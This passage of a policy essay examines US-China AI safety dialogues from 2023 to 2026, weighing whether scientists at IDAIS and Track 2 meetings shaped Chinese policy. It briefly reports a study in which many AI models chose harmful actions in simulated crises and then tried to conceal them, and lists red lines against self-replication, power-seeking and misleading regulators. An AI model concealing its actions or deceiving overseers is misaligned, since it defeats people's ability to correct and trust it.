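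Confidentiality protects participants but makes them harder to judge. The workshop on AI emergencies in July 2025 used the Chatham House Rule. Guest and colleagues recommended such a rule and suggested keeping some names secret. They also warned that institutions might keep staff away for fear that they would leak know-how to rivals, and that officials might treat a participant's remarks as an unauthorised attempt to influence foreign policy. A Chinese scientist may therefore stay silent about a model because the employer wants to protect it rather than because the Party has forbidden the subject. Staff at American companies have similar obligations to their employers.

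Commercial interests can also shape what people recommend. Tang Jie teaches at Tsinghua and is chief scientist of a company that sells AI models. Yao's institute trains many future founders of AI start-ups. Either man could have a financial or professional reason to prefer rules that his side can easily meet, as could a Western scientist at an AI company. The published accounts do not show that such interests changed any particular statement.

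Some of the obstacles come from the US. *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, described BAAI as closely involved in IDAIS. In March 2025 the US government put BAAI on the Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign organisations it considers a security risk. The listing does not forbid conversation, but Elmgren and colleagues think it is sure to discourage contact, because the legal limits are unclear for a subject as technical as AI. The digital economy delegates also asked the US government to make it easier for Chinese AI and semiconductor scholars to get conference visas, and to avoid unjustified refusals.

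### What is different from nuclear weapons

AI researchers publish much of their work, whereas a Chinese warhead designer in the 1990s could discuss very little of his, and an American colleague could check even less. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes a study that Xu Wei, a deputy of Yao's at Tsinghua, co-wrote. The researchers had 12 leading AI models make a total of 14,400 simulated decisions in crises such as war. Many of the models chose harmful actions and then tried to conceal them, and those with stronger reasoning abilities often showed higher risk. Other scientists can repeat the experiment on models that they can use themselves, so nobody has to trust Xu to believe the results.

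Shanghai AI Lab has gone further and tested 18 advanced models for dangerous abilities, partly with software from the British safety institute. Foreigners can check a Chinese claim directly when methods are shared and models are downloadable, whereas Meselson could not examine the tissue from Sverdlovsk until 1992. This works only for published models. If a company kept a stronger model private, foreigners would have to take its employees' word about it. China introduced new AI export controls in autumn 2026, though Concordia AI does not expect them to end the release of downloadable models.

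Many of the Chinese participants have also spent years abroad. Yao was a professor at Princeton before he moved to Tsinghua in 2004, Xue earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, and Zhang worked for Microsoft before joining Baidu. Some Chinese participants in the nuclear talks had also lived abroad, starting with Zhou Peiyuan, but China's weapons programme had to keep most of its experts at home. Participants with foreign careers can talk to colleagues without an interpreter, and their reputations do not depend entirely on the Chinese state. They are still not independent of the state, because their present posts and permission to travel depend on it.

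Misunderstandings can persist even when the Chinese participants speak good English. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and the digital economy delegates found that it did not match what Americans mean by AI security. A Chinese official who promises to pay more attention to *anquan* may mean censorship or data protection, while an American may hear a promise to keep AI from escaping human control. The nuclear experts had similar trouble with *weishe*, usually translated as "deterrence".

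The most important difference from the nuclear talks may be that private companies build many of the most advanced AI systems. The people who understood China's nuclear weapons best all worked for the state, so the state alone could decide to send them. No AI ministry has the same knowledge of what companies are training. In October 2025 the digital economy delegates recommended a high-level dialogue on loss of control that would bring together leading laboratories and safety experts. Bloomberg's report on travel limits, published seven months later, concerned the kind of company researchers such a dialogue would need.

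## What Chinese participants in AI dialogues have said, and what followed

On 18 July 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, warned the Security Council against letting AI become a "runaway wild horse". He asked countries to prevent "risks beyond human control" and ensure that people could press a stop button at critical moments. The first IDAIS meeting took place three months later, so the Chinese government did not get the idea that people might lose control of AI from its scientists' participation in that meeting.

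MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the speech along with later Chinese statements. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American organisation that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It has a reason to present China as a willing partner, and its memo leaves out unfavourable evidence. But the memo gives dates and sources, so readers can compare the official statements with the scientists' own.

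| Date | IDAIS | Chinese officials and official documents |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | – | Zhang Jun warns of risks beyond human control |
| October 2023 | Oxford: registration of powerful models, red lines, a third of research spending for safety | Global AI Governance Initiative supports a UN-based institution for AI |
| November 2023 | – | China signs the Bletchley Declaration on safe AI |
| March 2024 | Beijing: five specific red lines | – |
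| July 2024 | – | Shanghai Declaration; the Third Plenum calls for an "AI safety supervision system" |
| September 2024 | Venice: emergency plans, safety cases, verification | – |
| November 2024 | – | Xi and President Biden agree that AI should not control nuclear weapons |
| April 2025 | – | The Politburo holds a study session on AI |
| July 2025 | Shanghai: deceptive AI, "verifiable" red lines | Premier Li Qiang calls for a global framework; Global AI Governance Action Plan |
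| April 2026 | London: cyberattacks and biological misuse, delayed releases | – |
| July 2026 | – | Xi warns publicly that people could lose control of AI |

### Where the scientists went further

The Oxford statement repeated the official concern about control but described a much greater danger. IDAIS (2023) warned of a serious risk that future systems would escape human control altogether, and added that AI might threaten humanity's existence in the coming decades. None of the officials MIRI quotes mentioned extinction.

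Xi spoke about the risk of losing control of AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech, calls this his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. She cautions that "control" has had several meanings in Chinese policy, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. For example, the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) promises "controllability", and readers can't tell from the word alone which of these it means.

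On red lines the scientists were clearly ahead. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Beijing meeting, proposed that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious losses;
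- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines.

No official statement in MIRI's memo contains such a list. The closest is Xi and Biden's agreement on nuclear weapons, which limits what governments may hand over to AI but not what companies may build.

The scientists' proposals on registration also went further than government policy. China's existing product assessments mostly concerned political content, whereas IDAIS called for governments to register models and training runs above a certain level of capability or computing power, because of the harm such models might do. The Oxford statement extended this proposal to open-source copies.

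No official figure matched their call for safety spending. At both Oxford and Beijing they asked developers to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety. At Venice they asked instead for research funds worth "a significant fraction" of global spending, and the London statement of 2026 contains no figure. The published accounts do not explain why the participants dropped the one-third figure. Western companies had as much reason as Chinese ones to dislike it.

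The gap was widest on verification. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from Venice, called for methods that would let governments check developers' safety claims and perhaps each other's. It suggested independent audits, software that records what a developer has done, and devices built into AI chips. China's official proposals of 2023 and 2025 supported global institutions and a widely recognised framework, but the passages in MIRI's memo do not explain how one country would check another.

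In London in April 2026, Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin also signed a proposal that could hurt Chinese companies. In the statement, printed in full in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the signatories warned that within a year people with few resources could gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of a state. They therefore urged governments and developers to agree on thresholds that trigger testing before release and, where warranted, a delay, and to write those thresholds into a legal compact. They considered delays particularly important for downloadable models, because nobody can recall them.

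Three months later Xi reaffirmed China's commitment to open-source AI. The London statement did not ask for a ban, so the two positions are compatible, though they differ in emphasis. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) listed infrastructure, safeguards and evaluation among the statement's priorities but left out the delays. Another Tsinghua institute had already published the statement's full text in Chinese, so the omission did not conceal the delays.

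The Chinese and English versions differ at one point. In the English version, trillions of dollars and millions of lives are at stake, while the Chinese version has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The Chinese dollar figure is lower but the number of lives is higher, so the difference is probably a translation error.

### Why coming first proves little

Some of the scientists' proposals later appeared in official language or company plans, but this would probably have happened without the scientists. Suppose the IDAIS statements contain 20 separate proposals, each with a one-in-five chance of appearing in Chinese policy within three years for unrelated reasons. On average, four would appear. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one would appear is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 per cent.

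Scientists and officials can also respond to the same events. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, thinks Chinese leaders treated the safety of general-purpose models as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind American ones. As Chinese models approached the frontier, official rhetoric changed. If Lu is right, Xi might have given much the same speech in 2026 even if IDAIS had never met. An insider like Xue, who advises the State Council, may also know where policy is heading before the public does, so a statement he signs can come before a policy without having caused it.

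Distinctive wording is better evidence. The Venice statement proposed "early-warning thresholds", levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line. Five months later, Elmgren and colleagues report, CnAISDA's founding document called for "early warning thresholds" for AI that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. Yao, Xue, Fu and Zeng had signed the Venice statement and were all among CnAISDA's leading figures. They almost certainly brought the phrase to CnAISDA, but it spread no further than this association, to which they themselves belonged.

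In his July 2026 speech, Xi also called for laws, technological monitoring, and early warning and emergency response systems, according to the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. This is a poor match for the Venice proposal because Xi set no threshold, and Zhang Jun had already asked for warning and response mechanisms in 2023.

### Routes to the leadership

On the second day of the Beijing meeting in March 2024, the group, including its foreign scientists, presented its red lines directly to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, published by FAR.AI, a research organisation whose head had signed the statement, reports that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". They would probably have done so out of politeness whatever they thought of the red lines. According to IDAIS, the scientists also presented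 their Shanghai statement to senior officials and company executives in July 2025. Neither account names an official or describes a decision that followed.

The AI scientist Zheng Nanning spoke directly to China's top leaders at the Politburo's study session of 25 April 2025. ChinaTalk describes such sessions as regular two-hour meetings at which the leaders learn about a subject that Xi considers a priority. According to the official summary, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Zheng lectured and made suggestions, and Xi then urged self-reliance, a strong focus on applications, and development in a "beneficial, safe, and fair direction".

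One contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the session thought the summary closely matched older Party messages. The summary did not mention language models, AI agents or artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). The contributor took the choice of Zheng, who made his name in computer vision and pattern recognition, as a sign that the Politburo was not especially interested in these developments.

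Zheng's public warning about self-training AI came three months later. He may have given the Politburo the same warning in April, since outsiders saw only a summary of the session. Or he may have become worried afterwards, or decided that the subject was safe to raise once Xi had discussed AI's risks. Zheng was not one of the early IDAIS signatories, so his briefing is weak evidence that the dialogues reached the Politburo, even if his warning resembled the signatories'.

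At another study session, held in January 2026 on future technologies in general, Arcesati notes that Xi warned about loss of control. The published accounts do not connect that remark to any scientist.

The press is one route that outsiders can observe. In February 2026 the Party's main newspaper, People's Daily (2026), printed an interview with Zeng about superintelligence. Zeng said learning from human feedback, a standard way of teaching models to behave acceptably, would very probably fail with superintelligent systems. He also said it would be better to slow down a little and lay solid foundations for safety than to risk disaster. China Daily soon published an English version, *Superintelligence development* (2026).

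Zeng put this advice in a form the Party could welcome. He praised China's Global AI Governance Initiative. After his interviewer accused some developed countries of pressing the accelerator to the floor, he said that developed countries with advanced technology had a particular duty not to rush ahead without rules. Jia Qingguo did something similar when he quoted Xi in support of fewer travel restrictions. The interview shows that Chinese leaders could easily have read Zeng's argument, and that editors of a Party newspaper found it acceptable when it was aimed mostly at foreign countries.

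### What companies and regulators have done

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by an industry alliance under CAICT. The commitments closely resembled those leading developers had made at an international summit in Seoul that year, so the summit is a more obvious source for them than IDAIS. In July 2025, CnAISDA presented a slightly expanded version with a little more emphasis on severe risks, but DeepSeek did not sign it.

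In October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues found that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. Signatories elsewhere also fell short, though less uniformly.

Shanghai AI Lab did more, with its risk management framework and its tests of advanced models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American developer Anthropic, said the results brought Chinese testing closer to British and American practice in both the risks it covered and its methods. This work is stronger evidence of concern than a signature, because it takes staff and computing power and can embarrass domestic companies. But publishing its findings doesn't give the laboratory the power to make a company delay a model.

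Chinese regulators can impose requirements on AI developers, but they had asked for little by July 2026. Lu describes China's requirements for general-purpose models as modest, with most of the rules aimed at applications. The Third Plenum's 2024 call for a safety supervision system led many observers to expect an institute that would test advanced models. The body that emerged, CnAISDA, was designed mainly to speak to foreigners. Elmgren and colleagues say a larger domestic role for CnAISDA would be stronger evidence that the leadership cares about severe risks.

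Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected Xi's speech to lead to more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. When Arcesati wrote, the press was reporting possible restrictions on access to Chinese open-source models. She could not tell whether these came from fear of uncontrollable AI or fear that valuable know-how would leak abroad. The same restriction would serve both aims, so a government can look safety-minded while protecting its industry.

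### The dispute over sincerity

Sceptics point out that China has a lot to gain from talking about safety. Lu argues that a country that wants to lead in AI has to show that it shares other countries' concerns, particularly in markets where it hopes to sell its models. More than 200 prominent people, including AI researchers and former heads of state, had signed a call for international red lines in 2025, and Xi's language would appeal to that audience. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or merely opportunistic.

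Schaefer thinks China's new World AI Cooperation Organization has a commercial purpose, which is to draw developing countries towards Chinese AI. DigiChina's Johanna Costigan thinks China's offers may well appeal to countries without leading AI companies, but doubts that Beijing would put its promises of diversity and equality before its own political preferences. Both arguments are about the government's motives, so they do not show that Yao or Zeng is insincere.

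A harsher suspicion is that China wants safety agreements in order to slow down the United States. If an American company is six months ahead of a Chinese one and both actually stop work for a year, the American company keeps its lead. If only the American company stops, it ends the year six months behind. A country that planned to cheat would therefore want an agreement that nobody could verify. The Chinese scientists at Venice asked for verification, although they risked little by supporting it while no government was preparing to introduce it.

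American leaders worry about giving up their lead in AI. President Trump said in September 2026 that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve it, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The case for independence is strongest for individual participants. Zeng signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments in March 2023, four months before Zhang Jun's speech. In a public discussion with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, which MIRI also cites, Zeng said there was no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough, and Xue complained that existing agreements were fragmented. Yao warned in June 2025 that sufficiently intelligent models would deceive people. Official instruction seems unlikely to explain Zeng's views in early 2023, and he has kept to them since.

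Elmgren and colleagues offer some support for the idea that foreign contacts help such people at home. They believe that CnAISDA's panels at the 2025 conference in Shanghai introduced many listeners to subjects such as technical verification. They also see Shanghai AI Lab's tests as an example of good practice spreading through local institutions. But they judge that safety still comes second to development and growth in Chinese policy, and that CnAISDA had taken little substantive action.

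Many governments put development first. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes consultations, held before one international meeting, that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most of the other groups chose safety. At the same meeting, an American official stressed adoption and economic growth. China's emphasis on development is therefore poor evidence that its safety talk is insincere, unless one would conclude the same about many other countries.

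The sceptics have a stronger case about the state than about the scientists. Several participants held these concerns before they were useful to Beijing, but the government has not yet given up much by adopting similar language. It would be giving up more if it imposed a rule that delayed a leading Chinese model because the model was dangerous.

### What both sides gain, and what might leak

IDAIS has described its purpose as building a shared understanding of the risks and informing talks between governments. Brookings describes its dialogue with Tsinghua in similar terms, and says it rests on mutual interest rather than trust. It argues that both governments recognise that AI could cause a conflict to escalate by accident. The unofficial setting lets participants explore new subjects before their governments have settled on a position, when a good argument may still influence them.

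Americans also expect to learn about China. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials believe safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese hosts who read this will presumably be careful about what they disclose.

Yao has described a potential benefit for China. According to Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says*, he thinks Shanghai can attract foreign experts and become one of the world's most important centres for the governance of AI safety. The same article describes the 2025 Shanghai statement as the first global call to keep AI under human control, but Yao had signed an earlier one at Oxford.

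The main danger is that a conversation about safety will help a rival build more powerful systems. Explaining how to test whether a model can break into computers may require explaining how to get the best performance from it, and another country could use the same method to make its own model better at breaking in. Even a test result can help a competitor, who learns from it that a capability is achievable. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that disputes over access, verification and relative advantage could also harm the official talks.

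In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) recommend limited official talks in which the two countries would exchange technical practices on cybersecurity, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, without negotiating a treaty. The talks would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models.

Xiao Qian, of Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua, has suggested "joint or parallel" exercises. In parallel exercises, two countries could each rehearse the same AI emergency at home and compare their conclusions without opening their systems to each other. The Venice statement called for technical ways of checking a developer's claims while protecting its secrets. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), to which several IDAIS regulars contributed, also includes secure facilities for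 evaluating models among its research priorities.

Openly published tools, like the British testing software that Shanghai AI Lab used, largely avoid the problem because neither side has to hand over a model. This approach works less well for testing the most dangerous capabilities, because those tests may need to stay secret.

### The official talks of 2026

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. China treated them largely as diplomacy. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that the Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side, with technology agencies in supporting roles. The Chinese delegation objected strongly to American controls on AI chips. MacCarthy and Schonander say the meeting stalled and want future delegations to include both senior officials and technical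 experts.

After that, the two governments held no formal discussion of AI risks for two years. They still reached the agreement on nuclear weapons in November 2024, which Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits to the Geneva talks. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to restart official dialogue. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks and said they would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. In July, Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the talks were now planned for September.

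The dialogues began as part of trade consultations in New York. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) described the exchanges as candid and constructive. On 20 September Bessent proposed a system for the US and China to warn each other of AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that chip controls were not part of the discussion and that Beijing had not yet accepted the proposal.

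Within a week, both governments had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, in which the Americans call it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese an "AI Dialogue". Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, whereas the scientists at IDAIS would mean a far more powerful and still hypothetical kind. An incident involving "SI" could therefore be anything from a faulty chatbot to the escape of a system that nobody can stop.

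The channel was still vague in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public explanation of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. A warning also helps only if the other side believes it. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in the title of *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing first need "a habit of talking".

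Bessent expected the next round, in Shenzhen later that month, to cover testing advanced models before release and ways to keep people in command of them. Trump and Xi discussed AI there. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that the Chinese account repeated the aim of keeping AI "always under human control". Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, reports Bessent's claim that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

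Unofficial experts had already suggested much of this agenda. In 2024, the Venice statement called for incident reporting. The London statement urged the United States and China in particular to act against non-state attackers, a month before Bessent named the same aim. Around the Beijing summit, Xiao proposed communication mechanisms for AI incidents and exchanges on how to evaluate models. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also wanted incident reporting and early warning, but wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively" into frameworks defined by the United States alone.

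This does not mean that they introduced these ideas. The United States proposed the incident channel, and officials who remembered the nuclear hotline probably did not need a Chinese professor to suggest one. Bessent's concern about non-state actors could equally have come from American agencies worried about the new models' hacking abilities. Neither government credited an unofficial meeting in its announcement, as quoted in September.

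There is somewhat better evidence that unofficial contacts kept expertise available. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reports that while the diplomats met in Geneva in 2024, American and Chinese experts with close government ties were holding a separate and more detailed exchange in Thailand. That exchange was part of a continuing series. The Brookings and Tsinghua group also kept meeting during the two-year break, and Xiao and her colleague Sun Chenghao, of the Tsinghua side, published proposals just before the summit in Beijing. Concordia AI says such writings help shape the debate inside China but do not represent official policy. American officials also stayed in touch with people involved in these dialogues. Bessent set out his plans for Shenzhen in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, whose Track 2 delegates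 had a year earlier recommended a high-level dialogue on loss of control.
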